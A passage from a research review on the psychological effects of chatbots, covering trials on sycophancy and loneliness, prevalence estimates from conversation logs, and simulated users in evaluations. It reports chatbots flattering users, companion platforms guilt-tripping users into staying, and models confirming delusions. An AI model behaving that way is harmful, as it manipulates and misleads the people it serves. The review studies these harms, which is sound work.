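Ibrahim and colleagues favour a version of the first explanation, in which a chatbot that makes people feel understood without any effort raises the standard for friends. People who used the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, but with the sycophantic version the gap was only 0.13 points. The smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the researchers did not randomise how understood people felt. They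 also considered whether people came away with a lower opinion of whoever they had complained about, but in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more than a neutral one did.

The paper has little evidence that effects accumulate, although its full title ends with "over time". The finding about effort came from single conversations, and the change in where people would seek advice appeared early and then persisted. Of the measures taken after every session, only feeling understood by the chatbot increased over the three weeks.

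In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their chatbot's advice was the most useful. Offering users a choice of personalities is therefore unlikely to reduce sycophancy much.

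### Advice and well-being

Advice might help people who act on it, even if the conversation itself does nothing for them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 British adults each had a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o (the May 2024 version). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

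By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

Discussing a problem temporarily lowered well-being, perhaps because thinking about one's problems for 20 minutes is unpleasant. At the follow-up, the groups did not differ. Both groups had talked to GPT-4o, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The researchers screened every reply and replaced those that looked harmful. They estimate that without this filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message, so the trial tested a somewhat safer product than the public used.

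In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial of repeated advice, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some had a chatbot with no information about them, some had one with summaries of their earlier conversations, and some had one with their answers to a long questionnaire. About 10% of those who began dropped out, with no significant difference between groups. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and giving it personal information made no difference to this.

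Akbulut and colleagues attribute the growing closeness to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but everyone had all five conversations, so there was no group with less exposure for comparison. A more worrying result has the same weakness. After five days, people whose chatbot knew nothing about them, or only remembered earlier conversations, had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The chatbot may have caused this, but so might five days of dwelling on difficult relationships.

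Comfort did not fall in the group whose chatbot had their questionnaire answers. That group ended up significantly more comfortable asking experts than the group whose chatbot had no information about them, though the difference for asking friends was just short of significance. This comparison was randomised, so the chatbot's design probably affected comfort. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a stored profile feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a person, but they did not test this explanation.

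### Evidence of benefit

Other experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews several, including some of De Freitas's own. In De Freitas's experiments, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, each conversation reduced loneliness, but the effect did not build up.

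In another study in the review, which lasted six weeks, college students who received a wellness chatbot reported less loneliness and better well-being than students who received nothing. The longer trials above did not find such a lasting benefit. The result may partly reflect the comparison, since students who get nothing may feel neglected and those who get an app may expect it to help. When the alternative was a person, daily texting with a randomly assigned peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. De Freitas notes that the peers had briefly met in person first, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

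### Why the results differ

Five of the randomised trials measured loneliness or well-being after a delay or over repeated use:

| Trial | Amount of use | Chatbot | Compared with | Loneliness or well-being | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Daily for four weeks | GPT-4o | Other voices and topics | No significant effect of voice or topic | No significant effect on dependence |
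| Guingrich and Graziano | 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Replika | Word games | No significant difference | Fewer people kept up the activity |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | Llama 3.1 70B | Colder versions | No significant difference | More attachment, highest at a moderate dose |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in three weeks | GPT-4o, sycophantic | A neutral version | No significant difference in well-being | Slightly less satisfaction with social life |
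| Luettgau and colleagues | One 20-minute conversation | GPT-4o | A chat about hobbies | Brief dip, then no difference | More people followed advice |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared. A chatbot can be better company than a YouTube video but worse company than a person. Four of the five trials in the table compared one chatbot conversation with another, so they could not measure any effect that all chatbot conversations share. Only the trial with word games estimated the effect of using a companion chatbot instead of doing something else.

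The measures also cover different lengths of time. Someone who feels better for an hour after every chat may still answer a questionnaire about their life in general the same way as before. The experiments on momentary relief and the trials that found no change after several weeks could therefore both be right.

The chatbots also behaved differently. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so a trial that compared an ordinary model with an extremely affectionate one might find little difference and miss the peak. Most of the trials also used general-purpose models under the researchers' control. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which tried to stop users from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty. In an experiment, such tactics kept people talking for longer. Trials of chatbots that don't use these tactics may underestimate how much dependence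 companion products create.

The trials so far offer little evidence that lonely people gain or lose the most from using AI. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in reported social effects between 31 more vulnerable chatbot users and 47 less vulnerable ones, but those groups were too small to reveal much. In the much larger sycophancy trial, the main effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social networks. Both trials studied people who had signed up for paid research, and the loneliest AI companion users may be rare among them.

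### What a few weeks without an effect can exclude

With 155 people, Guingrich and Graziano had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect on loneliness. Kirk and colleagues had many more participants, and their intervals make an average difference of more than a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. This is good evidence that, over four weeks, a warm chatbot is neither much better nor much worse than a cold one for the average person's well-being. It doesn't rule out an effect of using any chatbot, because everyone in the comparison had one.

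These intervals are also consistent with large effects on a few people. If a chatbot made 2% of its users worse off by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would change by only 0.02 standard deviations, well inside the interval. Rare benefits would be just as hard to detect. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Without a comparison group, that study can't show how many of them would have lived anyway, but an average well-being score would probably miss even a real benefit of this kind.

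A four-week trial can't rule out effects that take a year to appear, or the distress of losing a companion after a long relationship. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users' posts on Reddit became sadder and contained more signs of poor mental health. Researchers could run longer trials, but they can't ethically make someone dependent on a chatbot and then take it away. Luettgau and colleagues limited their trial to one structured conversation partly for safety.

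Counting serious harms directly would take very large samples. Suppose that 1% of people have a serious decline in mental health during a month without a chatbot, and that a chatbot raises this to 2%. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the sample-size formula given earlier. That is more people per group than Kirk and colleagues had in all five versions of their month-long trial.

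## What records of real conversations can show

Harms too rare for a trial to detect may still show up in chatbot companies' records. These cover millions of conversations in which people behave as they do outside a paid study. Researchers can search the records for rare patterns and estimate how often those patterns occur.

### From conversations to a percentage

To produce such an estimate, researchers take a sample of conversations and remove details that could identify people. They then have a language model label each conversation, compare some of its labels with those of human readers, and calculate the share of conversations that show the pattern.

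Results from conversation records describe only the conversations sampled. Many outside researchers use *WildChat*, a public dataset. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with no account needed, to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses.

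WildChat's users, who sought out a free, anonymous chatbot on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models, are not typical. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later version of WildChat with Microsoft's private records of Bing Copilot conversations from 2024. By the end of the study periods, 55.3% of WildChat conversations were requests to write something, compared with 11.6% on Copilot. Simple factual questions made up 16.6% of WildChat conversations and 49.2% of Copilot's. WildChat as a whole looked most like the conversations of Copilot's heaviest users.

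Filtering narrows the population further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with WildChat's 478,498 English conversations, dropped immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest. The random sample represents the filtered conversations, but not all of WildChat, let alone everyone who uses a chatbot.

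Companies have better samples, but users don't expect a company's staff to read about their personal lives. Anthropic tries to protect users' privacy with a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model then removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts see the groups but not the conversations. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations about known topics, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines whether private details can still leak.

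Clio is good at finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. However, because it discards small groups of conversations, it also discards rare behaviour. To study a rare harm, researchers usually define it beforehand and have a model check every conversation in the sample for it.

### Checking the classifier

How well these models agree with human readers depends on the question. Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini judge whether users had completed the task they came with. Two people labelled a sample of the same conversations and agreed only 62% of the time. The model agreed with one of them 52% of the time and with the other 39%. The sample deliberately included many rarer labels, and the researchers estimate that agreement on typical conversations would be 72% and 81%. They also found that many "incomplete"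 WildChat conversations had no task to complete, because the user had typed only something like "Hi". They therefore treated the label as a sign of how concrete the user's request was.

Using two classifiers can show how much one of them misses. Zhao and colleagues ran two standard tools for detecting toxic text on WildChat. One flagged 8.12% of users' messages and the other 6.05%, but only 3.73% triggered both. The researchers read examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so either tool alone would have given too low a figure.

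For rare patterns, the bigger danger is usually false alarms. Suppose a pattern occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and a classifier catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In an invented sample of 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
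| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged conversations, about 8%, are real cases. A company that used the share of conversations that were flagged as its estimate would report 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate.

If researchers know how often the classifier errs, they can correct for it:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

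Here the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.001, which is the true rate. But if the false-alarm rate were mistakenly estimated at 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula would give about 0.002, double the true rate. To tell 0.9% from 1%, people would have to read tens of thousands of harmless conversations, which is expensive and defeats the purpose of protecting privacy.

A cheaper remedy is to run a second classifier on the conversations the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 real cases and about 10 false alarms, so 89% of the remaining conversations would be real. In practice, two language models will probably misclassify some of the same conversations, such as a novelist's draft of a suicide note.

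### Who has emotional conversations with ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) combined automatic classification with a survey. The researchers analysed over 3 million conversations from late 2024, concentrating on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Five broad classifiers screened for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. When one of these gave a positive result, narrower classifiers tested for signs such as the user expressing affection or ChatGPT calling the user "honey".

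The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, defined as anyone among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day of the study. The heavy users showed more of every signal. The researchers then examined about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English. Most signals were rare for the majority of these users, often appearing in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the tenth of users with the most signals showed them regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. This tenth comes from a group already selected for very heavy use, so the share of all ChatGPT users who behave like this must be far smaller.

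In mid-November 2024, 4,076 people answered a short survey on the ChatGPT website. Heavy users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups did not. About 400 respondents had enough English conversations to compare with their answers. Those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional signals in their chats. This is some evidence that the classifiers were detecting something real, but it is limited because people chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website although voice mode had started out on phones.

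The study also shows that a correlation in logs may not be causal. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most of the emotional signals were 3 to 10 times as common in voice chats as in text chats. But in the randomised trial that accompanied the analysis, people assigned to a voice did not clearly show more of these signals than people assigned to text. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud.

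### Estimates from Anthropic and OpenAI

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might leave people with less control over their own lives. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could rarely tell someone's deeper values from a transcript, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would disempower someone. For example, severe "reality distortion potential" means the model confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. Handing moral judgments over to the model counts as potential distortion of values, and having it make or script important personal decisions counts as potential distortion of actions.

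The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, the most common topic.

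The checks on the classifier were too weak to establish a rate as low as 0.076%. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. If the classifier wrongly rated one in every 1,300 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce the reported rate. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would bias the rate downwards. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise, and the difference between topics is more convincing than any single rate.

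They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, since someone who regrets a message may never come back to say so. That is plausible, but false alarms could also inflate the figures.

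OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress. Its definition of emotional reliance covers people who show possible signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

| Pattern | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
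| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is higher than the share of messages because a user who sends one worrying message and a hundred ordinary ones in a week is still counted. Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations, so it isn't comparable with either column. Small percentages can still represent many people. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million.

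OpenAI compares its detection problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also says its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. The announcement doesn't include the classifiers' error rates, so nobody outside the company can apply the correction above.

The announcement also reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies by 65% to 80%, depending on the type of distress. These reductions measure a change in the model's behaviour, not what happened to the people who received the replies. The prevalence figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since some people in any population this large will be suicidal or psychotic.

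### Why a trend needs care

Sharma and colleagues also analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the increase continued gradually over several months. The people who rated conversations may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. As models made fewer simple mistakes, complaints about them may have fallen, leaving emotional conversations as a larger share of those rated. The increase also appeared within the highest-risk topics, so a shift between topics can't explain all of it.

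Hicke and Tomlinson could separate some of these explanations because they followed about 12,000 individual Copilot users. Over six months, users as a group wrote more complex messages and attempted harder tasks. But individuals changed only about a third as much, and most of the trend came from new users who differed from earlier ones. The heaviest users had behaved differently from the start. Without tracking individuals, a researcher might have concluded that using Copilot had taught people to use it better.

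Among the rated conversations, people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with disempowerment potential, much as participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred flattering replies. Ratings were below average where users had acted against their values, often because they had said they regretted it. Ratings were above average where users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because the users still held those beliefs.

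### What survey answers add

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters. Of these users, 237 also donated chats for an extra $20, providing 4,664 sessions in total.

Of the respondents, 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots. But 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when they described their relationship with their favourite chatbot in their own words. Among the people who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. Human readers agreed with the model's classifications 93% of the time on average.

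These results don't show that most users were hiding their real motive. A person who comes for entertainment can also think of a favourite character as a friend. Donors contributed about 20 sessions each, and one companionship session was enough for a donor to be counted. The classifier also included romantic role-play, which may be closer to writing fiction than to having a relationship. The number of people who use AI for companionship therefore depends on whether we count those who use it mainly for that purpose, those who feel companionship with it, or those who have had at least one such conversation.

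Combining the sources also helped to test the link between companionship use and well-being. By all three measures, people who used chatbots more for companionship reported lower well-being. In the survey alone, this might have been because gloomy people's mood affected how they described both their lives and their chatbot use. The chat data make that less likely, because a classifier measured companionship from what people had typed. But the data don't show whether the companionship use or the lower well-being came first, and Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once. Other results were less consistent. Heavier use was associated with higher well-being in the full survey but not in the analysis that used the chats, perhaps because so few people donated their chats.

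### What the logs leave out

Logs don't record what the same people would have done without AI. If a chatbot encourages someone's delusion, that person might otherwise have found a forum that encouraged it more, or a sister might have talked them out of it. Logs also contain little about users' lives outside the chat. Phang and colleagues found a small group of heavy users whose conversations became more emotional over time, but could not tell whether the change was due to ChatGPT or to something like a bereavement.

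Most outcomes are also missing from the records. A user may ask for a breakup message and never mention whether they sent it. OpenAI notes that even the signs of risk that appear in a chat can be spread across many messages and become clear only over time, and Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately.

Companies hold most of the data, and they decide what to look for and what to publish. Anthropic has released the prompts behind its disempowerment study, so another company could run the same classifiers on its own chatbot's conversations. Outsiders mostly depend on public datasets or donated chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used chats from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Such donations let outsiders study serious cases in detail without a company's help, but these chats can't show how common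 such cases are, because the researchers sought out people who reported harm.

### Staged releases as experiments

Companies could supply the missing comparison through staged releases, which serve as natural experiments. Paskov and colleagues suggest using releases whose order depends on practical constraints, such as server capacity or regional scheduling.

Suppose a company adds memory to its chatbot in half of its regions in March and in the rest in June. It surveys users in February and again in May. In the early regions, the share who say they would be upset to lose the chatbot rises from 10% to 14%. In the late regions, it rises from 12% to 13%. Comparing the changes gives an estimated effect of 3 percentage points, which is the 4-point rise in the early regions minus the 1-point rise that happened without the feature. Comparing only the May figures would give 1 point, because the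 early regions started lower.

This estimate is right only if the early regions would also have risen by 1 point without the memory. Researchers can check whether the two sets of regions followed similar trends in earlier months, but they can't rule out a local event, such as a rival chatbot shutting down in half of the regions. Paskov and colleagues also mention releases by user tier, which are riskier because people who pay for early access are probably heavier users, and their attachment may already be growing faster.

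A staged release could have helped explain the increase in Anthropic's data in 2025. If a random half of users had received the new models a month later than the rest, Anthropic could have compared the two halves during that month. It would have needed to measure users' own messages or survey answers as well as the models' replies, because a classifier might flag a new model's style even if its users had not changed.

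To estimate the effect of having a chatbot at all, rather than a newer version of one, researchers would need a product that reached some places later than others. They would also need to survey people in both groups of places, since people without the product leave no logs. Consent is another difficulty. Phang and colleagues believe that users should be informed about experiments on their emotional well-being and choose whether to take part. A company would still need to ask people before linking their chats to survey answers about loneliness, even if it staggered the release because it lacked servers and not to run an experiment.

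## Simulated users and automatic tests as substitutes for people

Companies can look for harm in conversation records only after people have used a model. To test a model before release without recruiting anyone, researchers often use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person talking to the system under test. In the medical advice trial, simulated patients predicted real people's results badly. Other simulations have done better, depending on what researchers wanted to predict.

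### Building and scoring a simulated user

A simulated user usually has a persona, a goal, some facts to hold back and a rule for stopping. In a test of a companion chatbot, for example, the persona might be a recently divorced man of 50 who is deciding whether to go to a friend's wedding. He has spoken to nobody all week, but the simulator has instructions to reveal this only if the chatbot asks. Without that instruction, the simulator might reveal everything in its first message, and the test wouldn't show whether the chatbot asks good questions. The conversation stops after ten messages, or sooner if he decides.

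*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a fairly simple simulated-user test for 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as what the chatbot had most enjoyed as a child, and had a model adapt each one to eight situations, which produced 960 openings. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the user for five exchanges per conversation.

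Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, built more elaborate simulated participants to test AI interviewers, which are chatbots that question people for research. Each participant has a short persona, 200 written memories, and a low, medium or high setting for each of six traits, such as talkativeness and willingness to disclose. Only six of the memories contain insights the interviewer is meant to draw out. For each question, software retrieves the five memories that match it best, with some random noise to imitate forgetting, and a language model writes the answer. A simulated clock limits the interview to 30 minutes.

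Another language model usually scores the conversation. In AnthroBench, three judge models from different companies checked every reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counted if at least two judges found it. Software counted the remaining one, first-person pronouns. Other tests check a result, as τ-bench does when it checks whether a customer-service agent left the company's database in the right state. Automatic scores can mislead even when the users are real. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people played the customers and judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the τ-bench check to be successful.

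### Why researchers want them

Trials with people can be slow and expensive, as the biology trial was. A developer can run AnthroBench on a new model without recruiting anyone and repeat it after every change in training. Simulation also allows a more controlled comparison. Ivey and colleagues had all five of their AI interviewers question the same 30 simulated participants on each topic, whereas in their studies with people each interviewer had a different group.

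Simulation also exposes nobody to harm. In their paper on interaction harms, Ibrahim and colleagues call it promising for research on young people and on mental health risks, where experiments might hurt participants. But a simulation is hard to check when researchers can't safely study the people it simulates. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a test of mental health chatbots with simulated users, notes that nobody has settled what a realistic conversation looks like. The clinicians who judge realism may know therapy transcripts best, but people are much more direct with chatbots than with therapists.

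Researchers need separate evidence for each of three claims about simulated users: that they talk like people, that they rank models as people would, and that they predict a model's effects on people.

### Talking like people

Zhou and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, all with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Of the people's messages, 29.0% were short and 15.3% were polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% were short and 49.0% were polite. Simulators also tended to give more details at once and complain less than people did. In a small follow-up, the researchers wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on these findings. Some features of the model's behavior became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

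These differences are easy to miss when reading a transcript. Three experts rated Ivey and colleagues' simulated participants 3.51 out of 4 for realism, and the real ones 3.34. Simulators that match people's style may still behave differently. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), giving simulators examples of real messages raised their stylistic similarity to people from 0.88 to 0.97 (1 is identical), but their conversations still unfolded differently from real people's.

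A harder test is whether simulated users react to the chatbot as people do. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed an opinion of the user's. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared it with the real one. The table shows how often each pushed back:

| Chatbot's response to the user's opinion | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
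|---|---|---|
| Challenged it, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged it, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed it, correctly | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed it, incorrectly | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users mostly objected when the chatbot contradicted them, whereas Luna mostly objected to errors. In one conversation, the chatbot agreed with a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna refuted it, even though Luna was supposed to hold that opinion. In a sycophancy test, Luna would therefore push back mainly when the chatbot was wrong, so the test would miss chatbots that give in to mistaken users.

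Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did better as simulators, responding to disagreement about as much as people did, but they pushed back far too often overall. The labels for what counted as pushback and who was correct came from language models, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Ranking models as people do

A simulator can rank models correctly even when its messages are unlike those of real users. For example, if simulated customers are so easy to please that every model scores ten points too high, the ranking won't change. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, the standard simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, but its judgements of which results were relevant already agreed with the official reference judgements. Making its messages more realistic still removed one bias from the evaluation.

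Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people from 52 countries compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment, playing each participant from a profile. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the chatbots much as the people had. But they predicted individuals' choices far less accurately than was possible given how consistent those individuals were. They also chose different topics, and the order of the options swayed them more than it swayed people. A company could use simulated participants to guess which model will be more popular, but not to learn which users will dislike a given model.

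InterviewPlayground provides the strongest evidence for this second claim. Ivey and colleagues ran 15 studies with real people, one for each combination of the five AI interviewers and three topics. They compared the resulting 450 interviews, 30 per study, with simulated ones. Across 12 measures, such as how many planned topics were covered and how many leading questions were asked, the average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.86.

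The correlations were weakest for the two measures of how participants felt, at 0.60 for comfort and 0.67 for overall experience. With only 15 pairs of studies, a correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.85. Judging by the transcripts, the match may be weaker partly because real people who were uncomfortable often didn't say so during the interview and complained in the survey afterwards, while simulated participants said things like "I don't really want to get into it", which prompted the interviewer to move on. The researchers had also matched the simulated participants' mix of traits to real participants' descriptions of themselves, so anyone simulating a new population would first have to collect such descriptions.

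Absolute scores from tests with simulated users are less trustworthy than rankings. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users who are easy to deal with can distort rankings too. If one agent's main strength is dealing with vague or angry people, a test with clear and patient users won't show it.

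### Predicting effects on people

For the third claim, a simulation has to reproduce a treatment's effect. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some also saw an AI's verdict on each headline. The researchers gave three models a description of each participant, asked for the same ratings, and ran the same analysis on the results.

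Seeing the verdicts raised people's ratings slightly, and all three models' ratings moved in the same direction. The verdicts accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. GPT-5.2 came closest to this figure at 0.2%, followed by Google's Gemma 2 at 0.1%, but the figure for Llama 3.2, a very small model from Meta, was 16.8%. A researcher who had only the simulated results could not have been sure which model to trust.

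Checking whether the simulated answers look realistic doesn't solve this problem. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small language models predict the answers of 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, almost as good as those of standard statistical methods trained on human data, which were off by 23 to 24. But the language models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the statistical methods. When the researchers chose the prompt that produced the most realistic answers, the estimates of the effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases.

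The models also exaggerated how closely actions follow beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 in people and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers. Newer models may do better, but the error is worrying for safety tests because many feared harms depend on what people do after a conversation.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why a simulated experiment isn't equivalent to a randomised trial. A real participant is the same person whichever chatbot they get, but a simulated one has only a few specified traits, and the simulator infers the rest from the conversation, including what the chatbot under test has just said. For example, if a health coach uses technical language with a simulated 30-year-old man, the simulator may reply like a serious athlete. If a different coach speaks to him in general terms, the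 simulator may reply like someone who rarely exercises.

This could mislead. Suppose athletes rate any coach 6 out of 10 and inactive people rate any coach 8. The technical coach's simulated users turn out to be 80% athletes and give an average rating of 6.4. The other coach's users are 20% athletes and give an average of 7.6. The second coach appears 1.2 points better, although the two are equally good.

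Lin and colleagues suggest asking simulated users afterwards about something the coach could not have changed, such as their race. If the answers differ between conditions, the simulated populations differ. Specifying relevant traits in advance, such as how much the user exercises, reduces this bias. Adding less relevant traits helps only sometimes and can make the bias worse.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated changes of opinion differed significantly from human ones unless the simulation began with realistic opinions, and warns that even then errors may compound over a long simulation. None of these comparisons tested whether simulated users can predict loneliness or dependence after weeks of use.

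### The people a simulation leaves out

A persona such as "a 42-year-old Asian American" specifies very little about a person, and a model may fill the gaps with whatever it associates with the label. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that simulations misportray marginalised groups and make their members seem more alike than they are. Seshadri and colleagues, who recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users worked worst as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A developer who relied on simulated users could miss a fault that mainly affects those speakers.

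Kirk and colleagues found that their simulated participants were far more alike than the people they represented. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that judging one conversation at a time can hide this, because each simulated user may be believable even if the set as a whole has too few of some kinds of people.

This matters most when a harm falls on a minority. In the earlier invented example, a chatbot slightly reduced loneliness for 900 people and greatly increased it for 100 others. If a simulator only simulates people like the 900, the harm will never appear. Ten thousand more conversations would only give a more precise estimate for the wrong population. Ivey and colleagues deliberately varied their participants' traits but left out hostility and mental or physical impairment as too complex, high-stakes and rare to simulate yet. A safety test would particularly need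 to include some of those people.

### Must a person take part?

Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that evaluation at the human-interaction layer always requires human participants, because it studies people's experiences. They considered simulated participants too new to support responsible decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues accept simulation for some purposes when experiments with people have validated it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this approach "validate-then-simulate".

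The two positions are closer than they sound, because under Weidinger and colleagues' own layers, a test with simulated users is a capability evaluation, and it can be useful. They disagree over how far a validated simulation can stand in for people in a case where nobody has tested it. Researchers hardly need simulated results when they already have human results for the same model. Otherwise, they have to assume that a match between simulated and human results found elsewhere still holds. That assumption is reasonable for a new AI interviewer on a topic that InterviewPlayground has covered, but much weaker for a new kind of companion chatbot and a harm that takes months to develop.

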